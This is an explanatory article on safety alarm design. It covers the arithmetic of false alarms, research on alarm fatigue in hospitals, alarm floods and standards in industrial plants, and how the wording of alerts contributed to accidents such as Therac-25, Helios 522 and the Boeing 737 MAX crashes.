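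### Why most alarms for rare events are false

The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true, depends on three numbers. The base rate *p* is the share of checks in which the dangerous event is present. The detection rate *d* is the share of dangerous events that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of harmless checks that set it off anyway. True alarms therefore make up a fraction *pd* of all checks and false alarms a fraction (1 − *p*)*f*, so that

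PPV = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a machine encounters one dangerous event per 1,000 checks, detects 99% of them and gives a false alarm in 5% of harmless checks. In 100,000 checks there are 100 dangerous events, and 99 of them set off the alarm. So do 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless checks. Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms, about 2%, are true. The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise the machine as 95% accurate, because it is right in 95% of its checks.

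Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% leaves about 500 false alarms and raises the PPV to about 17%. Perfect detection would add only one true alarm. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.1%, roughly the base rate. Trial results can therefore mislead a buyer. If half the cases in the trial are dangerous, 95% of this machine's alarms will be true in the trial, but only 2% will be true in service.

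### What a lower threshold gains and costs

Cutting false alarms without losing any detections takes a better sensor or better software. Raising the threshold cuts false alarms but misses more dangerous cases, and lowering it does the reverse. The table shows the example machine's results per 100,000 checks as its threshold rises. It is based on the assumption that the machine gives each check a danger score, and that the scores of harmless and dangerous cases form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

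| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Dangerous events missed, out of 100 | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,980 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 1 | 2% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 8 | 16% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 25 | 60% |

Lowering the threshold from the second row to the first catches about one more dangerous event and adds 15,000 false alarms. Comparing only the harms, this is worthwhile if missing one event does more harm than about 16,000 needless responses, as it might for a stopped heart. Manufacturers also have their own reasons for caution, since a missed event can bring a lawsuit and a wasted minute of a nurse's time rarely does. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, a study of patient monitors, notes that manufacturers deliberately choose settings that allow many false alarms.

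Setting a threshold by weighing the harm of missed events against the harm of false alarms assumes that a person responds to the 20,000th alarm as well as to the first. If people respond less as false alarms multiply, a higher threshold can protect more patients even though the machine detects fewer events.

### Laboratory evidence on trust

In an experiment that Bliss, Gilson and Deaton published in 1995, alarms of varying reliability interrupted people as they worked on a demanding task. About nine in ten participants responded to a share of the alarms that roughly matched the share that were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The others responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

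If people followed probability matching strictly with the machine in the table, they would answer 2% of the alarms at a false-alarm rate of 5% and stop about 2 dangerous events in 100. At a rate of 0.05%, they would stop 45. If they answered every alarm, they would stop 99 at the 5% rate and 75 at the 0.05% rate, so the lower threshold would be better. The choice of threshold therefore depends on how the people who will do the job respond to alarms.

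Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies warnings, distinguished two kinds of trust that people place in an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means feeling free to do other things while it is silent. False alarms should mainly weaken compliance, while missed events should mainly weaken reliance and lead people to watch the gauges themselves. Dixon and Wickens found broadly this pattern in 2006, when participants controlled simulated unmanned aircraft, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems using an imperfect alarm. After missed events, participants checked the gauges more and did worse on their other tasks. False alarms made them slower to respond.

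A 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley complicated this account. False alarms weakened both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more than misses did. One plausible reason is that people notice every false alarm but may never learn of a missed event.

Also in 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined results from 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and estimated that people did worse with an aid than without one once its reliability fell below about 70%. The figure, now a popular rule of thumb, comes from a line fitted through scattered results. It also refers to the share of all the machine's judgements that are correct, which is very different from the PPV. The machine in the example is correct in 95% of its judgements, well above 70%, yet 98 of every 100 alarms are false.

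### Little sign of "cry wolf" in air traffic control

The strongest evidence against a general "cry wolf" effect comes from air traffic controllers at work. In the United States, software warns them when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. In a study published in 2009, Wickens and colleagues analysed aircraft tracks around 495 of these alerts and found that 45% were false, with a range from 28% to 58% between control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly.

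Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They could do this because they had the radar picture, which also let them see quickly whether an alert was false. Laboratory participants usually have little information besides the alarm and its past record, and ignoring it puts no one's life at risk.

The study shows that a false alarm reduces trust much less when the person can check it at a glance. But more than half of these alerts were true, so the study cannot show what controllers would do if only 2% were.

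### Two and a half million alarms

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per day at each bed, or about one every eight minutes.

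Four nurse researchers then judged 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm disturbances, using all the electrical recordings and, where the patient had the sensors, blood pressure and oxygen readings. They found that 88.8% of the alarms were false.

| Alarm | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers and pumps no blood) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
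| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (a moderate rhythm from the lower chambers) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow rhythm from the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 97% |

One patient, whose heart gave a weak electrical signal in most of the recordings, produced 45% of the alarms in the table, so the average is less typical than it looks. The conclusion still holds, because even if all of that patient's alarms were false, only about 20% of the remaining alarms were true.

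True alarms often needed no treatment either. The researchers confirmed 502 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, of which 334 came from a patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 episodes lasted 30 seconds, the duration at which guidelines call for treatment. All 12 were life-threatening and occurred in six patients. A nurse who ignored every ventricular tachycardia alarm would have been right more than 99% of the time but would have left those six patients without help.

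Drew and colleagues counted and judged alarms but did not time the staff's responses, so their study documents the conditions for alarm fatigue and does not measure how much fatigue there was.

### Do nurses respond more slowly after many needless alarms?

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed patients' rooms at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. In their 2015 paper, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, they examined alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They grouped these by how many non-actionable alarms (false alarms and nuisance alarms together) the same patient had produced in the previous two hours. The groups were 0 to 29, 30 to 79, and 80 or more. Response times grew longer from each group to the next, both in intensive care and on an ordinary ward. Almost no alert on the ward called for action, according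 to The Hospitalist's *99% of Medical-Device Monitoring Alerts Not Actionable* (2015).

Either alarm fatigue or a heavy workload would explain the result, since a nurse with several unstable patients hears more alarms and has less time to answer each one. The researchers therefore called for studies that measured workload and other influences at the same time.

Their own larger study, in 2017, covered 38 nurses, 100 children and 11,745 alarms. HealthDay reported that almost all the alarms were valid but only 50 were critical, and that nurses answered those 50 in about a minute on average. Half of all the alarms went unanswered for 10.4 minutes or longer. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reported that this time the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time, though other factors did.

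| Factor | Response time in minutes |
|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm, against any other alarm | 1.2 and 10.4 |
| Nurse caring for one patient, against more than two | 3.5 and 10.6 |
| Nurse with under a year's experience, against a year or more | 4.4 and 8.8 |
| Earlier alarms that needed intervention, against none | 5.5 and 10.7 |
| No family in the room, against family present | 6.3 and 11.7 |

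Nurses responded faster to children who had already needed help and to alarms that could mean a child was dying, and more slowly when a parent was there to call them. Most of this looks like sensible judgement. Bonafide and colleagues proposed that nurses use intuition and rules of thumb to decide how urgent an alarm is.

The 2017 result weakens the case for short-term fatigue, but a two-hour window is too short to detect habituation that builds up over years. The slower responses of experienced nurses could equally reflect such habituation or better judgement. All the nurses worked among constant alarms, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. Fifty critical alarms are also too few to show how long the slowest response to a dying patient might take.

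Most of the rhythm alarms at the San Francisco hospital were false, while nearly all the alarms at the Philadelphia hospital were correct but only about 1 in 235 was critical. A better sensor would help a great deal in San Francisco but hardly at all in Philadelphia, because nuisance alarms count as true positives in the PPV even though they need no action. Hospitals that want nurses to believe alarms therefore need to know what share call for action as well as what share are true. Much the same applies to drug-safety alerts, which prescribers override in large numbers.

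### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies suggest that a heavy alarm load mostly delays responses to minor alarms. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. The two busier departments averaged 120 alarms an hour. The researchers estimated that another 120 an hour would delay confirmation of high-severity alarms by about one second and low-severity alarms by 25 seconds. However, confirming an alarm is only the start of a response, and staff can do it without examining the patient.

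Recent trials don't settle whether reducing alarms saves patients. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) found 13 publications that met its criteria, eight of them reports of original work. Some interventions reduced noise or alarms, but the review could not establish that combining several measures worked better than using one, and it found little direct evidence on whether staff became better at noticing deterioration. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue, and study designs are often weak. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) compared two Israeli units before and after a change, and *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026) used a control group but did not assign nurses to it at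 random.

Rare disasters can happen even when staff respond well to alarms on average. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 at a prestigious American hospital after several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The evidence so far suggests that people still answer most alarms they recognise as serious and delay answering the rest, so designers should worry most about dangerous events whose alarms look like all the others.

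### Milford Haven and the alarm flood

Hospital monitors produce needless alarms all day. In a refinery or a power station, alarms may be manageable for weeks and then arrive by the hundred, because one fault disturbs everything connected to it. Engineers call this an alarm flood. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant faced one in 1979, but a British accident led to numerical limits.

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff tried to keep running a unit that they should have shut down, and a valve stayed closed while the control system showed it as open. Liquid accumulated until a pipe in the flare system failed and released hydrocarbons, which exploded. The accident injured 26 people. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), found that the excessive number of alarms made the operators'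 response less effective, and that the screens gave no proper overview of the process. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* summarises these findings.

HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* recounts that the alarms had continued for about five hours. In the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 of them, one every 2.4 seconds. If reading and understanding an alarm takes ten seconds, two people sharing the work would have needed 23 minutes to get through them all, without acting on any. The priorities helped little because the designers had classed 87% of the alarms as high priority.

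Disbelief was only part of this failure. Accurate alarms would have overwhelmed the operators just as quickly, because there were too many to handle in the time available. Disbelief and overload can also occur together. Operators at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, received 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident, and routinely ignored them, according to the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011). Explosions there in September 1998 killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks.

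### How many alarms one operator can handle

Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* notes that research for HSE in 1998 concluded that the problems at Milford Haven were widespread and preventable. The following year the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published Publication 191, a guide to alarm systems written with HSE's help and now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024). ISA, an automation society, published an American standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and led the work on an international version, IEC 62682, which came out in 2014.

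The main target is an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes, or 144 a day. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the chemical engineers' professional body, bases this on the roughly ten minutes an operator needs to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover before turning to the next one. One hospital bed in San Francisco produced more audible alarms than this target allows for a whole control-room console.

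Plants have often been far from the targets. The Energy Institute compared them with typical figures from three industries.

| Measure | Target | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in 10 minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Alarms that stay on | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
| Low, medium and high priority (%) | 80/15/5 | 25/40/35 | 25/40/35 | 25/40/35 |

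The target for normal operation is achievable. Reising and Montgomery (2005) studied 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals, and about a third met the target.

A good average can hide a useless alarm system, however. If the 275 alarms at Milford Haven had been spread over a whole day, they would have averaged fewer than two every ten minutes, which the IChemE guide rates as suboptimal but not poor. The standards therefore also limit the peak. A flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five, and the system should spend less than 1% of its time in flood. This limit still allows more than 80 hours of flooding a year. A plant manager should check when those hours occur, because operators need alarms most when the process is unstable.

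### Removing and delaying alarms

The most effective remedy is to remove alarms that call for no response, because sorting them doesn't make them useful. HSE says every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time for it. If nobody can state the response, the signal belongs in a log. The San Francisco hospital could have applied this principle to accelerated ventricular rhythm, which guidelines say needs no treatment. The manufacturer had set that alarm to appear as silent text, but the hospital had added a sound. The alarm made up a third of the rhythm alarms the researchers judged, and none of its 4,361 occurrences accompanied a cardiac or respiratory arrest.

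A few alarms usually produce most of the activity. At a petrochemical plant described by the Energy Institute, nine alarms produced 85% of it, and one of them sounded 921 times in a week. The company removed 25% of its alarms and changed another 15%. The number of alarms that stayed on permanently fell from 30 to 8, and the average rate fell by 26%. But the rate had started at one a minute, so operators still received about seven times the recommended number.

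A plant has to review the hazards before removing an alarm, because its risk calculation may include a tenfold reduction in risk for the operator's response to that alarm. Without the alarm, that reduction no longer applies.

If a machine waits a set time before sounding an alarm, conditions that correct themselves within that time don't trigger one. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. Görges and colleagues used observations from an adult intensive care unit to estimate in 2009 that a 19-second delay would have removed about two thirds of the alarms that staff ignored or that led to nothing useful.

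Some of those short alarms may have ended because somebody helped the baby. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* found that 67% of low-priority oxygen alarms cleared without anyone silencing them, but the alarm records could not show whether a nurse had given oxygen or moved the baby. If a hospital treats all such alarms as needless, it could remove warnings that its nurses act on quickly.

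Delaying an alarm also leaves less time to respond. A thirty-second delay is harmless for a change in the heart's electrical signal that matters only after a minute, and 91% of those alarms in San Francisco lasted no longer than a minute. The same delay would be dangerous for ventricular fibrillation, in which the chance of survival falls with each minute without a shock. Uber's one-second suppression of braking in Tempe was a delay of this kind, and it used up almost all the time that remained before impact.

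### Wider limits and agreement between sensors

Widening a limit, so that the alarm sounds only at a more extreme value, works best when staff fit the limit to the patient. One San Francisco patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat had an average heart rate of 130 to 135 beats a minute, but the upper limit was set at 130. The monitor produced 15,433 alarms for a fast heart rate and 15,296 for the irregular rhythm, which the staff already knew about. In total, the patient had 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues suggest that a nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to silent text.

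Setting alarm thresholds requires someone with the authority to do it. Ron and colleagues report that most Israeli hospitals have let only physicians set thresholds, so the nurse who hears the alarm cannot change them. At Boston Medical Center, Whalen and colleagues tested several changes on a cardiac ward and reported the results in 2014. The hospital widened heart-rate limits, silenced duplicate alarms, and upgraded the remaining heart-rate alarms so that a nurse had to deal with each one. Audible alarms fell by 89%, though the wider limits may account for only part of the drop.

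Engineers also add a deadband so that an alarm doesn't sound repeatedly when a reading hovers around its limit. If a blood oxygen alarm starts below 90% and stops at 90%, a patient whose reading drifts between 89% and 91% sets it off with every dip. With a deadband, the alarm still starts below 90% but stops only above, say, 92%.

Combining signals can reduce false alarms more than changing the threshold does. Suppose two sensors each have the 99% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate of the earlier example, and the alarm sounds only when both agree. If their errors are independent, the detection rate falls to 98%, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.25%, and the PPV rises from 2% to 28%. A single sensor with its threshold raised to reach the same PPV would miss many more events.

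Errors in different sensors often have a shared cause. In one San Francisco recording, movement produced a signal that looked like a dangerous heart rhythm and also corrupted the breathing signal, which then showed 162 breaths a minute. Blood pressure, which the monitor measured by a different method, stayed normal, showing that the alarm was false. Designers should therefore combine sensors that fail for different reasons. They also need a rule for missing sensors, because a monitor that requires confirmation from a disconnected sensor will not sound an alarm.

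In a plant, combining also means grouping the alarms that follow from one fault. When a pump stops, low flow, low pressure and falling temperature downstream are predictable, so an operator gains little from a separate alarm for each. NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022) describes software that changes alarm settings according to whether equipment is starting, running or stopped, and temporarily suppresses the alarms that a known event would cause. The danger is that the operator could miss a second fault if its alarm is among those suppressed.

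### Priorities and recipients

Priorities help people choose among the alarms that remain. The NIH bulletin describes the most common method, a grid that combines the severity of the consequences with the time available to respond. The 80/15/5 split in the standards keeps the top category rare enough to stand out. Nurses in Philadelphia and emergency staff in Sweden responded much faster to the most serious alarms, so people use priorities when they have them. This also means that an emergency wrongly classified as minor will wait as long as the minor alarms do.

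San Francisco's monitors used the same urgent, continuous sound for ventricular tachycardia and ventricular fibrillation, but 13% of the tachycardia alarms were true, compared with 68% of the fibrillation alarms. Nurses could tell from the sound how serious the condition would be if the alarm was true, but not how likely it was to be true.

The last remedy is to send each alarm to the person who can deal with it. For example, a technician can replace a loose sensor without interrupting a nurse who is treating another patient. Some hospitals, including the one in Philadelphia, can send an alarm to the nurse's phone. Routing doesn't reduce the number of alarms, and it removes the chance that a colleague will hear one and help. An alarm that goes unanswered for a set time therefore needs to go to somebody else.

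Training staff to cope with the existing alarms seems to achieve less. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and to 46.9% afterwards. They still responded late, inadequately or not at all to more than half of the alarms.

### Checking that no true alarm has gone

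The IChemE guide recommends testing proposed changes against the alarm records of the past month or year. This is quick and shows how many alarms the changes would remove. To find out whether any of those alarms mattered, reviewers also need a record of dangerous events, including those that set off no alarm.

These events are so rare that a short trial gives little evidence of how often a new setting misses them. In one month, only six of the 461 San Francisco patients had sustained ventricular tachycardia. If a new setting caught all six, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% would take about 59 such patients without a miss, or about ten months in the same five units. Hospitals can reach that number sooner by pooling their recordings.

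Operators who have no official way to silence a useless alarm tend to improvise, for example by taping over the buzzer, which leaves no time limit and no record for engineers. Control systems can instead offer shelving, which hides an alarm for a limited time and then restores it automatically in case the operator forgets. Engineers can use the list of shelved alarms to decide which ones to repair or remove.

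## Wording alerts and questions so that they cannot be misread

Someone can hear an alarm in time, believe it, and still do the wrong thing if they misunderstand it. Questions carry the same risk, because a person who misreads one may answer quickly and confidently, and the machine will act on that answer.

### What an alert has to contain

Anyone who receives an alert needs to know what is wrong, where it is, how urgent it is, what to do, by when, and what will happen if they don't act. A plant alarm can cover nearly all of this in 17 words: "Coolant pump 2 has stopped. Start pump 3 within 8 minutes, or the reactor will shut down." Its colour and sound can show the urgency.

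Most adults read about four words a second and take in about two and a half by ear, so this message takes about four seconds to read or seven to hear. That is short enough when eight minutes remain, but too long for a driver who has to brake within seven seconds. When there is less time, the alert has to rely more on training. Pilots who hear "Pull up" can respond at once because they have already learned what the danger is and how to escape it.

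*Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on designing cockpit alerts, recommends a fixed order for text messages. A general heading comes first, such as "HYD" for hydraulics, then the subsystem or location, then the condition, such as "FAIL". The message should lead the crew to the right checklist, which contains the actions. This works in a cockpit because pilots practise with the checklists. Someone who sees an alert once a year and has no checklist to hand needs the action in the message itself.

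The guidance calls for the most urgent warnings to use spoken words that prompt an instinctive response. It also advises against opening a spoken message with "don't", because a pilot who misses the first word of "Don't descend" hears an instruction to descend.

### Levels of urgency in aviation and medicine

The American rule on airliner alerts, the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), sorts alerts by how soon the crew must know about a condition and how soon they must respond. Its counterpart for alarms on medical equipment is the international standard IEC 60601-1-8.

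| Level | Aviation | Medical equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Warning (red): know now, respond now | High priority (flashing red): respond immediately |
| Middle | Caution (amber or yellow): know now, respond afterwards | Medium priority (flashing yellow): respond promptly |
| Lowest | Advisory (any colour except red or green): know, and perhaps respond later | Low priority (steady yellow or cyan): be aware |

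Under the aviation rule, warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, for example as a light and a sound. Designers must also limit other uses of red, amber and yellow in the cockpit so that these colours keep their meaning. Under the medical standard, a manufacturer sets each alert's priority according to how severe the harm could be and how soon it could begin.

The aviation rule covers a whole cockpit, while the medical standard applies mostly to one device at a time. A ventilator and a drug pump at the same bed can therefore both raise high-priority alarms without showing the nurse which to deal with first. Both schemes rank alarms only by urgency, not by how likely they are to be true.

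Sounds can carry meaning as well as urgency. The 2006 edition of the medical standard offered short melodies for different kinds of alarm, but nurses had trouble telling the melodies apart. A 2020 amendment introduced sounds that resemble their subject, such as a heartbeat for circulation and rattling pills for drug delivery. Judy Edworthy and colleagues had found in experiments that people identified these types of sounds far more accurately than the melodies.

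### Therac-25: a code and a key

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) examines six massive overdoses that it gave to patients between June 1985 and January 1987. The overdoses caused deaths and serious injuries.

*The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the article, explains that the machine stopped in one of two ways when it detected an error. A "treatment suspend" required the operator to reset the whole machine, while a "treatment pause" let the operator resume by pressing a single key, "P" for "proceed".

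On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator corrected a typing mistake in a patient's treatment settings too quickly for the software to register the change properly. The machine fired a beam that was far too strong, then paused treatment and displayed "Malfunction 54". The operator's manual did not explain the code. Another sheet described it only as a "dose input 2" error, which the manufacturer later said meant a dose either too high or too low. The screen also showed a dose of only 6 units out of the 202 prescribed. The operator pressed "P" to resume treatment, and the machine fired again at the patient, who was trying to get up. The patient died five months later.

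The operator's response was reasonable, because on some days the machine stopped about 40 times for dose-rate problems, usually underdoses, and operators normally pressed "P" to continue. People form the same habit with confirmation prompts that appear too often.

A clearer message could have prevented the second shot, though not the first overdose, which was over in about a second. It might also have made the hospital and the manufacturer take the incident more seriously. The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, and the hospital put the machine back into service. On 11 April the same operator saw "Malfunction 54" again, after another fatal overdose.

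To be safe, the message also had to state that the dose was unknown. The beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured the dose, so the software calculated that the patient had received too little. Replacing the code with plain English, such as "Underdose: press P to continue", would have made the message easy to understand but just as dangerous.

### Rewriting "Malfunction 54"

A better alert might read, "The beam in Room 2 is off. The patient's dose is unknown and may be far too high. Go to the patient now. Keep the beam off until a physicist has checked the dose, because another dose could kill the patient."

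| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| A red light and a sound used only for possible overdoses | The operator can distinguish this stop from the routine ones |
| "Room 2: beam off" | It identifies the place and the machine's present state |
| "Dose unknown, may be far too high" | It replaces the code and discloses what the machine cannot measure |
| "Go to the patient now" | It gives the first action and the deadline |
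| "Keep the beam off until a physicist has checked the dose" | It sets the condition for resuming, and is safer than "Do not resume", which reverses its meaning if the reader skips "not" |
| "Another dose could kill" | It gives the reason to accept the delay |
| No "P" key | A reset takes long enough for the operator to read the message |

Operators would start to ignore the new alert if it appeared 40 times a day. The software would have to show it only for readings that an overdose could explain, and show a milder message when the machine stops for a known, harmless reason.

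### Helios 522: one horn with two meanings

On 14 August 2005, a Boeing 737 of the Cypriot airline Helios Airways took off from Larnaca with its pressurisation selector set to manual, and the cabin failed to pressurise as the aircraft climbed (AAIASB, the Greek accident investigation board, *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522*, 2006). An intermittent horn warned of the thin air in the cabin, but the 737 used the same horn on the ground to warn that the aircraft was not correctly set up for take-off. The crew mistook it for a false take-off warning (EASA, the European aviation safety agency, 2009). The captain reported a take-off warning to the airline's operations staff as the aircraft climbed through 16,000 feet (Lacagnina, *Missed Opportunities*, 2007).

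The take-off warning works only on the ground, so in flight the horn could only mean a problem with cabin altitude. The pilots had to work that out while they were losing oxygen. They had probably heard the horn before as a take-off warning and might never have heard it as a cabin altitude warning. A person breathing thin air has 20 to 30 minutes of useful consciousness at 18,000 feet but only about three to five at 25,000, so the longer the pilots misread the horn, the less able they were to correct the mistake.

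Other signals followed, including the main caution light and an indication that the passengers' oxygen masks had dropped. Both pilots lost consciousness, and the autopilot kept the aircraft flying until the fuel ran out. All 121 people on board died. According to FlightGlobal's *Arguments and controversy surround crash report*, the investigators listed the crew's failure to identify these warnings among the direct causes.

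According to the FAA, the accident had many precursors and led to changes in the 737's cockpit, including separate lights labelled for cabin altitude and take-off configuration. Giving every condition its own sound instead would be impractical, because people can learn only a limited number. The 2010 guidance puts the limit at fewer than ten distinctive tones, and recommends a light or vibration to resolve any doubt when one sound has several meanings.

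### Boeing 737 MAX: many alerts from one fault

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a sensor on the left side gave a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The reading was about 20 degrees higher than the right-hand sensor's on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian one.

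NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how this one fault produced several alerts and effects, each suggesting a different problem.

| What the crew saw or felt | What it suggested |
|---|---|
| The captain's control column shook | The aircraft was about to stall |
| "IAS DISAGREE" | An airspeed reading was wrong |
| "ALT DISAGREE" | An altitude reading was wrong |
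| The aircraft kept pushing its own nose down | The stabiliser, the movable surface on the tail that sets the aircraft's pitch, was running away |

The last effect came from MCAS, software that lowered the nose when a sensor showed a high angle of attack. If the pilots countered it with the trim switches and the false reading continued, it started again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight it did this more than 20 times in six minutes. Boeing had an alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge. The crews therefore had no message identifying the common cause.

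In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and counter it immediately. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser but did not simulate the failed sensor, so the test pilots did not face the shaking column or the conflicting instruments. The NTSB objected that Boeing had not considered how these signals together would affect a pilot's response. The crews of the two crashed aircraft, and of the Lion Air flight before the first crash, responded in three different ways, none of which matched the assumption. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had once taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator.

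A message naming the faulty sensor would probably have shortened the diagnosis, but the crews also needed the right actions in the right order. On the earlier Lion Air flight, the pilots noticed the automatic movement, switched off the electric trim and landed safely after working through three checklists. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the same switches after the second nose-down input, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the controls. An alert with only the words "switch off electric trim" would have left out the step of first bringing the nose back into balance.

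The NTSB compared these crashes with Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed probes. French investigators found that a succession of failure messages had not helped the crew connect the symptoms with the right procedure. One remedy is to group the alerts that follow from one fault, as in an industrial plant, into what the FAA's guidance calls an "umbrella message". If the machine cannot identify the cause, it can at least mark which alarm came first, as the FAA's 2003 design standard *Automation* recommends.

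### What regulators changed after the crashes

The NTSB's seven recommendations to the FAA included testing pilots' responses with all the alerts that a failure might set off, and developing displays that make the most important action clear. Before the MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020, the FAA required Boeing to make MCAS compare both sensors and to make the sensor-disagreement alert work on every aircraft.

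Congress went further in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, which requires manufacturers to base their assumptions about pilots' response times on tests, analysis or other technical validation once the FAA has issued the necessary regulations. New airliner types also need an alerting system that separates warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew prioritise. The alerting requirement exempts applications filed before 27 December 2020, which allowed the MAX 7 and MAX 10 to keep the family's older alerting design.

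*Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (FAA, 2025) sets out the two improvements, or equivalents, that MAX aircraft must have in return for the exemption. One is a further source of angle-of-attack data, calculated from other measurements. The other is a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, so that a false one does not distract the crew for the rest of the flight. The deadlines for the whole MAX family run from 20 October 2026, when the FAA certified the MAX 10. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) gives them as October 2027 for newly certificated aircraft and October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash, for those already flying.

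A switch that silences a warning creates a risk, so the alerting rule requires that the means of suppressing a faulty alert be hard to operate by accident or out of habit, and that the crew can see clearly when they have used it. The Therac-25's "P" key would not have met these requirements.

### Should an alert describe the problem or give an order?

An alert that gives an instruction saves the person from working out what to do, but it passes on any mistake in the machine's diagnosis. In a 2001 experiment, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches in which ice built up on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a display that showed what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if the display gave instructions. Crocoll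 and Coury found a similar pattern in 1990 with an aid for identifying aircraft.

The choice therefore depends on how often the machine is right. Suppose that, when the diagnosis is correct, 95% of people respond correctly to an order and 90% to a description. When the diagnosis is wrong, 40% respond correctly to an order and 65% to a description. With these invented figures, orders produce more correct responses only if the diagnosis is right more than five times in six. The threshold would be higher if following a wrong order did more harm than responding slowly to a real problem.

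Orders make most sense when the sensors are reliable and seconds matter, as with the airborne collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. But people need to know which order takes precedence. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, that system told a Russian crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller and collided with another aircraft, whose system had told its pilots to descend. The collision killed 71 people.

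Spoken alerts reach people who are looking elsewhere, but they take time to hear. In simulator experiments published in 1980, Carol Simpson and Douglas Williams found that putting a warning tone before a spoken message lengthened pilots' total response time. Adding a word of context made the message longer but did not lengthen the response time. This suggests that an extra word can make up for the time it takes to hear by making the message easier to understand.

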